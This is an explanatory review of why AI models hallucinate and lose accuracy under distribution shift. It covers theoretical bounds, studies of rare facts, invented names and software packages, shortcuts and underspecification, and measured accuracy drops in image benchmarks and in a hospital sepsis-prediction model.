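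Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) set out the assumptions in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*: each document contains one statement, documents are drawn independently, and none contains a falsehood. Two further assumptions are that plausible false statements vastly outnumber true ones and that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Real training text contains errors, which would normally add to hallucinations.

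This last assumption excludes facts that follow from rules. A model that has learned to compare numbers can correctly judge that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that pair. Kalai and Vempala call such facts systematic and find no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong. They also find none for facts that appear many times in the training data, such as the titles of well-known books.

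The original theorem covered only text that a model generates without a question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended it to questions, with "I don't know" as a permitted answer. They assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and that questions in use have the same distribution as those in training. With probability of at least 99%, the error rate then satisfies:

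error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, W is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, N is the number of training examples, and δ is a measure of miscalibration. Their example is birthdays. Einstein's birthday appears in many places, but another person's may appear in only one obituary. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

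The exact limit is a little lower. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is about 0.5 percentage points. With 100 million examples, the third term is about 1.5 points, which leaves 18% before subtracting δ. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is 90 points, and the theorem gives no guarantee. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate close to s, so no argument from these assumptions alone could raise the limit much.

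A model can avoid the bound by abstaining. For example, a program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never be wrong, but it would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because "I don't know" would be far more common in its answers than in its training text. Training a model only to predict text discourages so much abstention, since the loss falls when the model's probabilities match those of the text. Later stages of training can teach a model to abstain, although tests that reward guessing work against this.

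In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship with bigram models, which choose each item based on how often it followed the previous item in training. They trained each model on 10,000 statements about films and varied the singleton rate, the share of facts that appeared only once. As this rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. It rose only half as much because miscalibration also increased, and the bound subtracts miscalibration.

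The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true fails in much of science, where some are more plausible than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two language models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. Across their training datasets, the share of singletons, examples whose combination of elements appeared only once, ranged from 0 to 100%. They then tested the models on materials first recorded after the period covered by the training data. More singletons led to more correct discoveries, even when the number of different combinations was held fixed. On unseen materials from the same period as the training data, discoveries and hallucinations rose together. A high singleton rate is therefore only partly a defect, since it also goes with the ability to guess correctly beyond the data.

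### How accuracy depends on frequency

Before 2025, the broadest evidence on rare cases came from image models. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five collections of captioned web images, and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. Each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency raised performance by roughly the same amount. If ten times as many images of a bird add 10 points of accuracy, for example, going from 50% to 80% takes a thousand times as many. The pattern remained after the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests, and appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions.

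More than two thirds of the concepts were almost absent from the collections. The researchers built a test from 290 of the rarest, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, though the gap seemed to narrow as models got larger.

Later work on language models separates the effect of size from that of frequency. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored each reference from 0 to 1 for being real, accurate and relevant. For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, the best fit was:

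score = σ(1.48 log₁₀P + 0.46 log₁₀S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appears in the training data. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The formula explains about 60% of the variation in scores. According to this fit, doubling a model's size helps about as much as having ten times as many works on the topic.

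Larger models can recall rarer facts. The references that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Kalai and Vempala had pointed out that their theorem does not make errors about most publications unavoidable, because these appear in many places. They suggested that limited model capacity could also cause such errors, and these results fit that explanation.

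The remaining gap is large, however. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the second topic. Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, and both numbers are far outside the range they fitted. The study is also correlational, because the researchers didn't add text on a topic to see whether recall improved.

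### Names that do not exist

A model that reliably knows about rare things should also recognise when a name refers to nothing. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, built 62,411 nonexistent terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", by recombining parts of real ones and discarding any that appeared in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens. They counted every response that did not abstain as a hallucination.

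Six widely used open models hallucinated about invented names 16.2% of the time on average when asked whether the thing existed, but 33.4% when asked what the name meant. Overall rates for these models ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The low rates partly reflect general caution, because the models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on real ones.

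In the Qwen 3 family, hallucinations mostly became rarer as models grew to 14 billion parameters, then increased at 32 billion. On questions about where an invented entity was located or took place, the rate rose from 16% to 43%. The newest commercial model in the study was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, so the results do not establish how later ones behave. Jung and Gonen also checked whether invented names are a fair substitute for rare real ones. Across models and question types, abstention on invented names had a correlation of 0.755 with abstention on rare names, compared with 0.322 for common names.

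Models sometimes invent the name of a software package and tell a programmer to install it, which is dangerous because an attacker can register malicious code under that name. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found that invented packages made up, on average, 5.2% of package mentions by commercial models and 21.7% by open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models and checked the names against the live package registries. The rates ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini.

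The best rate had not improved, but open-weight models may have caught up. DeepSeek V3.2, the one in Churilov's test, had a rate of 4.80%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the newer generation because it includes small, cheap models and GPT-5.4-mini ran at its lowest reasoning setting. All five models also invented the same 104 names.

The distinction between systematic and arbitrary facts helps to explain which of these errors scale removes. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil. Some broke a theorem or contained contradictory requirements. Others named a package or feature that sounded real but did not exist. The table shows how often models wrote code or made claims with no basis in reality:

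| Request | Models up to 7 billion parameters | Models of 80 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible in theory | 84% | 32% |
| Plausible but nonexistent name | 88% | 61% |
| Nonexistent JavaScript or Rust package only | 100% | 85% |

A model can use general principles to work out that two requirements contradict each other, but not that a JavaScript package called "dotenv-vault-lite" does not exist. Of the 17 models, 16 wrote as if it did. Misspelled versions of real package names fooled the models only 14% of the time, presumably because the real names were familiar. One large model, MiniMax-M3, was fooled by plausible names 31% of the time, much less often than the others, so the average for large models is not a fixed limit. The models were not overly cautious, wrongly refusing only one of 1,547 similar requests that could be fulfilled.

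### Looking facts up and filling gaps

A model does not need to store rare facts if it can look them up. Retrieval systems search a database or the web and add what they find to the model's input, so one document containing the fact can be enough. Kalai and Vempala argue that retrieval makes sense even when the database contains only the training data, because a database can store a fact exactly after one appearance. Smith and colleagues recommend retrieval for the rarest topics and cite earlier work that reached the same conclusion, but they did not test it themselves.

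Jung and Gonen noticed that the commercial versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude often declined to answer when asked about invented names after a web search, probably because the search found nothing. They did not measure how often this happened. They expect problems with rare terms that return only a few results, with languages that have less material online, and in medical or security settings where a model might not be allowed to search.

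Looking up a software package is simple. A registry's reply normally shows whether a name exists, and Churilov's program sent 14,821 requests to the registries and related services without a server error. This check would catch most invented packages before anyone installed them, but a package that exists can still be unsafe. At least 23 of the names that models suggested had once hosted malware that the registries later removed. The check would also miss some fabrications. In 18% of the hallucinations about plausible names that Dasu and colleagues recorded, the code used only real components, and the false claim was in a comment, a name or the explanation.

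Developers can also add data chosen to fill known gaps, or repeat some of the examples they already have. Miao and Kearns found that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut hallucinations by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight set-ups they tried with fine-tuned language models. Repetition adds no new facts, but it makes a model overconfident about the repeated ones, so the model generates them more often and invents less. Developers usually remove duplicates from training text, but this result suggests that they should sometimes keep or even add them.

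Synthetic data can make rare concepts more common in a training set, but a model still needs many examples of each. Udandarao and colleagues found the same logarithmic gains with synthetic images as with real ones. The advantage of synthetic data is that developers can choose which concepts to add examples of, if they know which are missing.

Specialised training has had mixed results. Jung and Gonen found that MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, hallucinated 47% of the time on invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model. But BioMistral, a biomedical version of Mistral, hallucinated more often than the general model (76% versus 67%), as did a legal version on invented legal terms (90% versus 64%). More text from a field can teach a model the field's rare facts, but it can also make the model more likely to answer questions about things that do not exist.

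## Why does accuracy drop when conditions change?

Rare cases cause errors even when the mix of cases in use is the same as in training. If the mix changes, average accuracy can fall sharply even though the model is unchanged. How far it can fall depends on what has changed and whether the training data covered the new cases at all.

### Three kinds of shift

A case consists of an input x and its right answer y. The training distribution gives each such pair a probability P(x, y), which factors in two ways:

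P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of the answer given the input, and P(x | y) is the probability of the input given the answer. The standard kinds of distribution shift differ in which factor changes:

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the mix of inputs | P(y \| x) | A car with a pedestrian detector starts to drive more at night |
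| Label shift | P(y), the frequency of each answer | P(x \| y) | Flu spreads, but its symptoms are the same |
| Concept shift | P(y \| x), the relation between input and answer | Possibly P(x) | A new user wants the newsletters that other users reported as spam |

One system can face several of these shifts at once. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter trained on some people's email and then used by someone else. Every user receives a different mix of email, which is covariate shift. The filter can still help the new user if people mostly agree on what spam is, but where they disagree, there is concept shift too.

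Label shift, a change in how common each label is, can turn the best rule into a bad one even when each disease's symptoms stay the same. Suppose 90% of flu patients have a fever, and so do 10% of other patients. When 5% of a clinic's patients have flu, only about a third of those with a fever have it, so the most accurate rule is to always answer "not flu", which is wrong 5% of the time. In an outbreak where half the patients have flu, that rule is wrong 50% of the time, while the rule "fever means flu" would be wrong only 10% of the time. A clinic that knows the new frequency of flu can correct for it with Bayes' rule.

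Developers often struggle to tell covariate shift from concept shift, because they need the right answers for some new cases and often have only the inputs. *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022) describes most assumptions about which kind of shift has occurred as untestable in practice.

### Familiar cases at new frequencies

Suppose a detector is right on 99% of daytime images and 80% of night images. If 95% of the images are taken during the day, its accuracy is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 80% = 98.05%. A delivery company that does half its driving at night would get 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 80% = 89.5%. The error rate rises from 1.95% to 10.5%, even though the model's accuracy on each kind of image is the same.

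A simple bound limits this kind of increase. Suppose no case, meaning an input together with its right answer, is more than 1/λ times as frequent in use as in training, for some λ between 0 and 1. Then:

error in use ≤ (1/λ) × training-distribution error

The bound holds because the error rate is the sum of the frequencies of all the cases that the model gets wrong. In use, each of these frequencies is at most 1/λ times what it was in training, so the error rate is too. In the example, night images became ten times as frequent, so 1/λ is 10 and the bound is 19.5%. The true error is lower because some of the errors are on daytime images, which became less frequent.

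This bound is good news for developers who can collect more of the same data. *Domain adaptation*, a 2012 paper, investigates whether a larger sample from one distribution can replace a sample from another. It can when the ratio is limited, provided that the sample is large enough to reduce the training-distribution error sufficiently. If 1/λ is 10, guaranteeing an error rate of 1% in use requires a training-distribution error of 0.1%. Reaching 0.1% takes about ten times as much data as reaching 1% if error is inversely proportional to the sample size, and far more if it falls as slowly as the loss of language models does.

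The bound gives no guarantee for kinds of cases that are missing from the training distribution. If that distribution contains no night images, for example, no finite value of 1/λ is large enough, and the error at night could be anything up to 100%.

Conditions that are very rare in the training data are almost as bad as those that never appear. Suppose one training image in 10,000 shows thick fog, and the detector fails on every one of them. This adds only 0.01 percentage points to its average error, and a random test set of 10,000 images has a 37% chance of containing no fog at all. If the car then spends a week in thick fog, fog is 10,000 times more common than in training. So 1/λ is 10,000 and the bound on the error is 10,000 × 0.01% = 100%, which matches the detector's actual error in fog.

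Li and Teng (2026) proved a similar result in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* for programs that predict sequences, as language models do. They assume that each training sequence comes from one of many environments, such as different tasks, and that the model's total loss is within η bits of the best possible. Averaged over the training mix, the model's extra squared error is then at most 0.69η. If no environment is more than C times as common in use as in training, the extra error is at most on the order of log C + Cη. The first term comes from expecting the wrong mix, and the second comes from the model's own imperfection, multiplied by C.

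They also showed how badly a model can perform in a single rare environment. Suppose a model predicts sequences of zeros and ones, and a particular opening occurs once in a million sequences. The model could guess at random for the 1,000 predictions after that opening, and its average loss per sequence would rise by at most 0.001 bits. But in an environment where every sequence starts with that opening, all 1,000 of those predictions would be useless.

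### A bound for inputs that are new

New inputs may still be similar to old ones. The best-known bound for this situation, by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, applies to yes-or-no tasks and a set of candidate rules that is not too rich:

error in new conditions ≤ error in old conditions + ½d + J + sampling term

The error in old conditions is the training-distribution error, which more training data usually lowers.

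The quantity ½d measures how much the new inputs differ from the old ones in ways that affect how often the candidate rules disagree. Each pair of rules has one rate of disagreement on old inputs and another on new inputs, and ½d is the largest difference between these two rates across all pairs. For example, if two rules agree on every daytime image but disagree on 30% of night images, ½d is at least 30 percentage points, and no amount of daytime data can show which rule is right at night.

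Developers can estimate d without knowing any right answers. They train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The more mistakes the best such classifier makes, the smaller d is. The sampling term covers the error in this estimate, and it shrinks as developers collect more unlabelled inputs. With 100,000 old inputs and 100,000 new ones, it is still about 20 percentage points at 95% confidence for a set of rules with a VC dimension of 10. VC dimension is a standard measure of how rich a set of rules is, and 10 is tiny by the standards of neural networks.

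The last term, J, is the lowest sum of old and new error rates that any single candidate rule can achieve. If J is large, no candidate does well in both conditions, and we cannot expect training on old data to find a good rule for the new conditions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues write this term as λ, but it is unrelated to the frequency ratio above.

For the proof, let h be the trained rule and h* the rule that achieves J. In the new conditions, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher on new inputs than on old ones. On old inputs, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The error of h in the new conditions is therefore at most the sum of its old error, the old and new errors of h*, and ½d.

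*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that unlabelled data cannot reveal J. In a whole-number version of its construction, the old inputs are the odd numbers from 1 to 99, and the right answer for all of them is "safe". The new inputs are the even numbers from 2 to 100. Each candidate rule answers "safe" below some threshold and "unsafe" above it. The two sets are so closely interleaved that ½d is only 2 percentage points. A rule that always answers "safe" has no error on the old inputs.

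In one possible world, every even number is also safe, so J is zero and the rule is perfect. In another, every even number is unsafe, J is 98%, and the rule is always wrong. A learner sees the same labelled odd numbers and the same unlabelled even numbers in both worlds. Any answer it gives for an even number is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%.

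From this the researchers proved that, for any learning method and any amount of labelled old data and unlabelled new data, some set of right answers gives the method at least a 50% chance of being wrong on at least half of the new cases. This holds even if d is arbitrarily small and the only change is covariate shift, a condition the odd and even numbers meet trivially because no number occurs in both sets. It also holds if J is small but d is not. When both are small, old data is enough to get close to the best candidate rule in the new conditions.

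Two common remedies do not avoid this problem. One gives more weight in training to old examples that resemble the new inputs. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the right answer is "yes" below 70, "no" from 70 to 90, and "yes" again above 90. The candidate rules answer "yes" below a threshold and "no" above it, so ordinary training puts the threshold at 70. If all new inputs are above 90 and their right answer is "yes", the ordinary rule is always wrong, and reweighting makes it always right. If their right answer is "no", the ordinary rule is always right, and reweighting makes it always wrong. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues interleaved old and new inputs as before, which made these two situations indistinguishable from the data, with no concept shift in either.

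The other remedy transforms the inputs so that old and new ones look alike, which makes d small. Subtracting 1 from every even number reduces d to zero, but in the world where even numbers are unsafe, the rule is still wrong every time. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives another example where the transformed inputs match and the old error is low, yet the model fails. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) reports failures with real images too, including when the only change was a black border, which rarely changes the right answer.

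*Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a version of the bound in which the error in new conditions is at most the sum of four terms: the error of the best candidate rule in those conditions, a sampling term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, twice the average change in the right answers, and twice the distance between the old and new inputs. Quadrupling the amount of old data halves the sampling term but doesn't change the other three.

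### Shortcuts

These theorems concern the worst case for any learning method. Neural networks also fail in more specific ways, the best known of which is relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes image classifiers that failed to recognise a cow on a beach and one that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Cows and sheep usually stand on grass, so grass is real evidence that they are present.

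A model may rely on the background even when it can also use the animal's shape, because the background can be the more accurate cue in training. In a made-up example, a model must tell cows from camels, which are equally common. In the training distribution, 95% of cows stand on grass and 95% of camels stand on sand, so classifying by background alone is wrong 5% of the time. Classifying by shape alone is wrong 10% of the time, equally often on either background.

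When shape and background point to different animals, the background is more likely to be right. The most accurate predictor with these two features therefore always follows the background. More photographs from the same distribution would only make the model surer of this. The table shows what happens if the correlation disappears, and if it reverses so that 90% of cows stand on sand and 90% of camels on grass:

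| Rule | Training distribution | No correlation | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the background | 95% | 50% | 10% |
| Follow the shape | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The model's confidence also becomes misleading. In the training distribution, shape and background agree in 86% of photographs, and their shared prediction is correct in 99.4% of those. After the reversal, they agree in only 18% of photographs, and their shared prediction is correct in half of those. A model that was perfectly calibrated before the reversal would still assign 99.4% confidence to these predictions.

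More data could help indirectly. If it taught the model to judge shapes with 99% accuracy, the best predictor would use shape instead of background, and the reversal would do little harm. But this works only if shape becomes a better guide than background within the training distribution. Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large and varied datasets usually contain many patterns that models can use as shortcuts, some of them almost invisible to people.

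This example also shows that the kind of shift depends on how the input is described. If the input is the whole photograph, a cow on sand is still a cow, so only the inputs have shifted. But if the model has reduced the photograph to "grass or sand" and a rough shape, the right answer for the same input has changed, which is concept shift.

### Underspecification

Training favors a shortcut because it lowers the error on the training distribution. In other cases, several rules do equally well on that distribution, and the data gives no reason to prefer any of them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally good test scores that may behave differently in other conditions.

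Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which sets the parameters' starting values, among other things. On the ordinary ImageNet test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A developer could have learned almost nothing from the ordinary test scores about which copy would be most accurate on pixelated images. Similarly, models that diagnose eye disease from photographs of the retina had nearly the same scores on images from familiar cameras, but their scores diverged on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

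A model that stops using a shortcut may lose accuracy on familiar data. Doctors often mark suspicious moles with ink before surgery, so ink in a photograph predicts cancer, and a model that ignored the ink would score worse on photographs from the same source. If a training procedure is only underspecified, a developer can pick a model that does better in new conditions without losing accuracy on the old ones. But someone first has to think of a test that separates the models, such as the pixelated images. More data from the same mix helps only if it contains cases on which the competing rules give different answers.

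### Feature contamination

Networks can also come to depend on features that are unrelated to the right answer, such as the background. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proved that this happens in a simple network even when other features determine the answer perfectly.

The cause is how most networks process a weighted sum. A typical unit, called a ReLU, outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. During training, each unit tends to specialise in one class, so a "cow" unit gives a positive output for cows and zero for camels. When a cow appears, the training algorithm strengthens the unit's weights for whatever is in the picture, including the background. A camel on the same background would push the background weights back down by an equal amount, but the unit outputs zero for camels, so its weights are not corrected. In a purely linear network, both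 classes affect every unit and the two effects cancel, and the researchers proved that the background weights stay close to zero.

The background weights do no harm as long as the background contributes what it did in training. Suppose a cow unit receives 0.5 from the animal and 0.5 from the background, for a total of 1. If the background contributes −0.5 in new conditions, the total is zero and the unit no longer responds to the cow. In the researchers' model, loss on the training distribution becomes very small while loss in the new conditions stays large. The proof covers two-layer networks on yes-or-no tasks where background features change sign, but a similar effect appeared in their experiments with other designs.

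To test whether bad features explain failures in real networks, researchers trained student networks to copy good features from teacher models. The teachers included CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned web images and which performs well under many shifts. Each student had the same design as its teacher and learned to reproduce the teacher's internal description of every training image. The students did about as well as the teachers on familiar images. But on five ImageNet-based tests with shifted images, they kept only about half of the teachers' advantage over ordinary models, and they did worse still on wildlife photographs from new cameras and on a collection that mixes photographs with drawings.

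Zhang and colleagues argue that shortcuts cannot explain this gap, because a student network that copied its teacher's shortcuts should lose about as much accuracy from them as the teacher does. Feature contamination fits the result, but so does underspecification, since many different networks could match the teacher on the training images and differ from it on other images.

### Why old data is often useful anyway

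Without an assumption that links the old conditions to the new ones, no amount of old data can guarantee accuracy in the new ones. The usual reply is that real shifts are seldom arbitrary. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues write that adapting to new conditions clearly works in practice for people, animals and machines, and that old and new distributions are often quite similar. For example, a word that is a noun in a newspaper is usually also a noun in an email, so a program that learned grammar from one should do reasonably well on the other.

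*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) likewise states that theoretical guarantees are impossible in general but become possible once one restricts how the conditions may differ. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) found in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that even partial knowledge of the shift helps. They proved a bound on the extra loss of a model trained in the standard way. The part of the bound that comes from the shift grows in proportion to the shift's size, and they proved that no better general rate is possible. They then compared two methods that train a model to be more cautious. One protects against every shift up to a chosen size, and does better when developers know how large the shift will be but not its direction. The other limits how quickly losses grow as conditions move away from those in training, and can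 do better when developers know the direction but badly underestimate the size. For instance, a company that expects demand to rise by an unknown amount would hold more stock in advance. With either method, the extra caution is wasteful if the shift never comes.

However, accuracy can drop even when the shift is far from arbitrary. In the model that Zhang and colleagues analysed, a rule based on the features that determine the answer would have had no error in either condition, but the network still failed because of how it learned. Staying accurate therefore requires both a helpful link between old and new conditions and a training method that uses it. Training on more varied data may make the method more likely to use that link, and Zhang and colleagues conjecture that such training reduces feature contamination.

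Developers can also replace part of the assumption with evidence by labelling some new cases and training on a weighted average of the errors on new and old cases. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved that giving the new cases a weight of α multiplies the contribution of ½d + J by 1 − α, although a small new sample makes the result noisier. Developers can also use labelled cases for testing. With 400 independent night images and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the score is 2 percentage points, which is small enough to show that the detector is much worse at night. A million unlabelled night images could not show this. However, developers can only plan such a test if they know in advance that the car will drive at night.

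## How large are the drops in practice?

Researchers have to measure how large a drop a real change in conditions causes, because no theorem gives its size. They test systems on labelled cases from hospitals, cameras, regions or years that the training data did not cover. Their results range from no drop to a fall from about 97% to 36%.

### Measuring a drop fairly

Subtracting a model's score on new cases from its score on familiar ones can overstate the effect of unfamiliarity, because the new cases may be harder for any model. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of finding heads of wheat in photographs of fields. With invented numbers, suppose a detector trained in Europe finds 80% of the heads there and 60% in North America. If wheat grows more densely in the North American fields, even a detector trained on those fields might find only 65%. Unfamiliarity would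 then account for 5 of the 20 points, and the denser wheat for the other 15.

A fairer comparison tests two models on the same cases from the new conditions, one trained without any examples from those conditions and one trained with some. This requires many labelled examples from the new conditions, so researchers often have to simply subtract a model's accuracy in the new conditions from its accuracy in familiar ones.

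### Photographs

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to Flickr, the original source, in about the same years as the original images. They then paid online workers to pick out the images that showed each category, with instructions closely based on the original ones.

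Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Chance could explain only about one point of the drop. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. When the right category only had to be among the model's top five guesses, its accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

The later models lost the least accuracy on the new tests, which is the opposite of what we would expect if developers had tuned their models to the original test images. Developers had used those images for almost a decade, so the later models had been through the most tuning. Each extra percentage point on the original test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the original scores were useful for comparing models, but not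 for predicting how often a model would be right.

Recht and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with a simple formula:

accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

Here s is a model's skill, μ is the average difficulty of the images, σ is the spread of their difficulty, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If μ rises, every model loses accuracy but their ranking stays the same. An increase that lowers the best model's accuracy from 82.9% to 72.2% would lower that of AlexNet, a much older network, from 56.5% to about 42%. AlexNet actually scored 44%.

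The difficulty seems to have come from which images the workers picked. At least ten workers judged each image, and the researchers recorded the share who selected it for its category. When the researchers chose new images whose shares matched those of the original images, average accuracy was 12 points lower than on the original test. When they chose the new images with the highest shares, it was 2 points higher. Both new sets came from the same pool of photographs, and the researchers had checked the labels by hand. Ten votes give a noisy estimate of an image's share, so the matched images may still have been somewhat harder than the originals. But in a check on CIFAR-10, people did about equally well on the original images and on the new ones that models found hardest.

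WILDS, by Koh and colleagues, covers larger changes. Its ten collections take their test cases from new cameras, hospitals, regions or users, or from groups that a model handles badly. Standard models of the time did worse on the shifted cases in all ten. A program that looked for tumours in tissue slides was right 93.2% of the time at the hospitals that supplied its training data, but 70.3% at a new one. The wheat collection allowed a fairer comparison, because two detectors were tested on the same new regions. The one trained partly on images from those regions scored 63.3%, and the one trained without them scored 49.6%.

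Three training methods designed to cope with shifts mostly failed to help. The exception was a filter for toxic comments, which was 92.2% accurate overall but only 56.0% accurate on comments mentioning the demographic group it handled worst. Training that focused on the worst-handled group raised the lower figure to 70.0%.

These ten results cannot show how common large drops are, because Koh and colleagues chose the collections for their large drops. They also describe collections that they left out. In those, models that sorted product reviews into positive and negative often lost only a little accuracy on new product categories or in later years, and so did models for Yelp reviews when the users changed. Models that recognised objects in driving scenes lost no appreciable accuracy in new locations.

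Another rejected dataset had a real gap, but with a different cause. The task was to predict whether pedestrians stopped by New York police on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Models did worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the data, and training models specifically on the groups they did worst on did not reduce the gap. The researchers suspect that the records are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.

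Accuracy can fall steeply even when the training data is varied. *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026) cites a 2020 study of a network trained on more than 3 million wildlife photographs from 18 projects across the United States. The network was about 97% accurate on familiar data, but its accuracy dropped to as low as 36% on other collections from the same region. Since 36% was the worst result, the network would probably have done better on a typical new collection.

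O'Shea-Wheller and Murray conclude that most, if not all, current measures of whether a model will transfer are severely misleading outside tightly constrained tasks. Recht and colleagues' results count against so broad a claim, because the models' rankings stayed stable and the old scores still identified the better ones. But rankings do not always hold, and O'Shea-Wheller and Murray cite a 2025 study of programs that track the posture of birds in flocks, in which the programs with the best standard scores were not the most accurate when people checked the results by hand. They recommend that researchers publish tools that let users test a model on their own labelled images before relying on it.

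### Hospitals

In medicine, the definition of the right answer can differ between hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a hospital software supplier, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The usual measure of such a model is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

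Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model raised an alert in 18% of these stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

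Much of the gap may come from differences in how sepsis was defined and timed. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use, and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. The model also used antibiotics as an input. They are a strong clue that a patient has sepsis, but an alert based on them may only tell doctors what they already suspect.

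Results at other hospitals varied widely too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range.

The second version of the model did much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, which ran in the background on the same patients. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version.

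This is a good result in new hospitals, but the conditions favored the model. All four health systems had adjusted it on their own past patients before using it, so the study cannot show how well it would transfer without local data. The researchers also defined sepsis using a set of criteria called Sepsis-3, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the new version as trained on the same criteria. The study left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count result, because the model is unreliable for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases.

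Even after local training, hospitals needed different alert thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases. To catch 60%, Michigan had to set its threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. At these thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. The model did better where more cases began in the emergency department. Sepsis that develops during a hospital stay is harder to predict, so differences in patients explain some of the variation between hospitals. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients.

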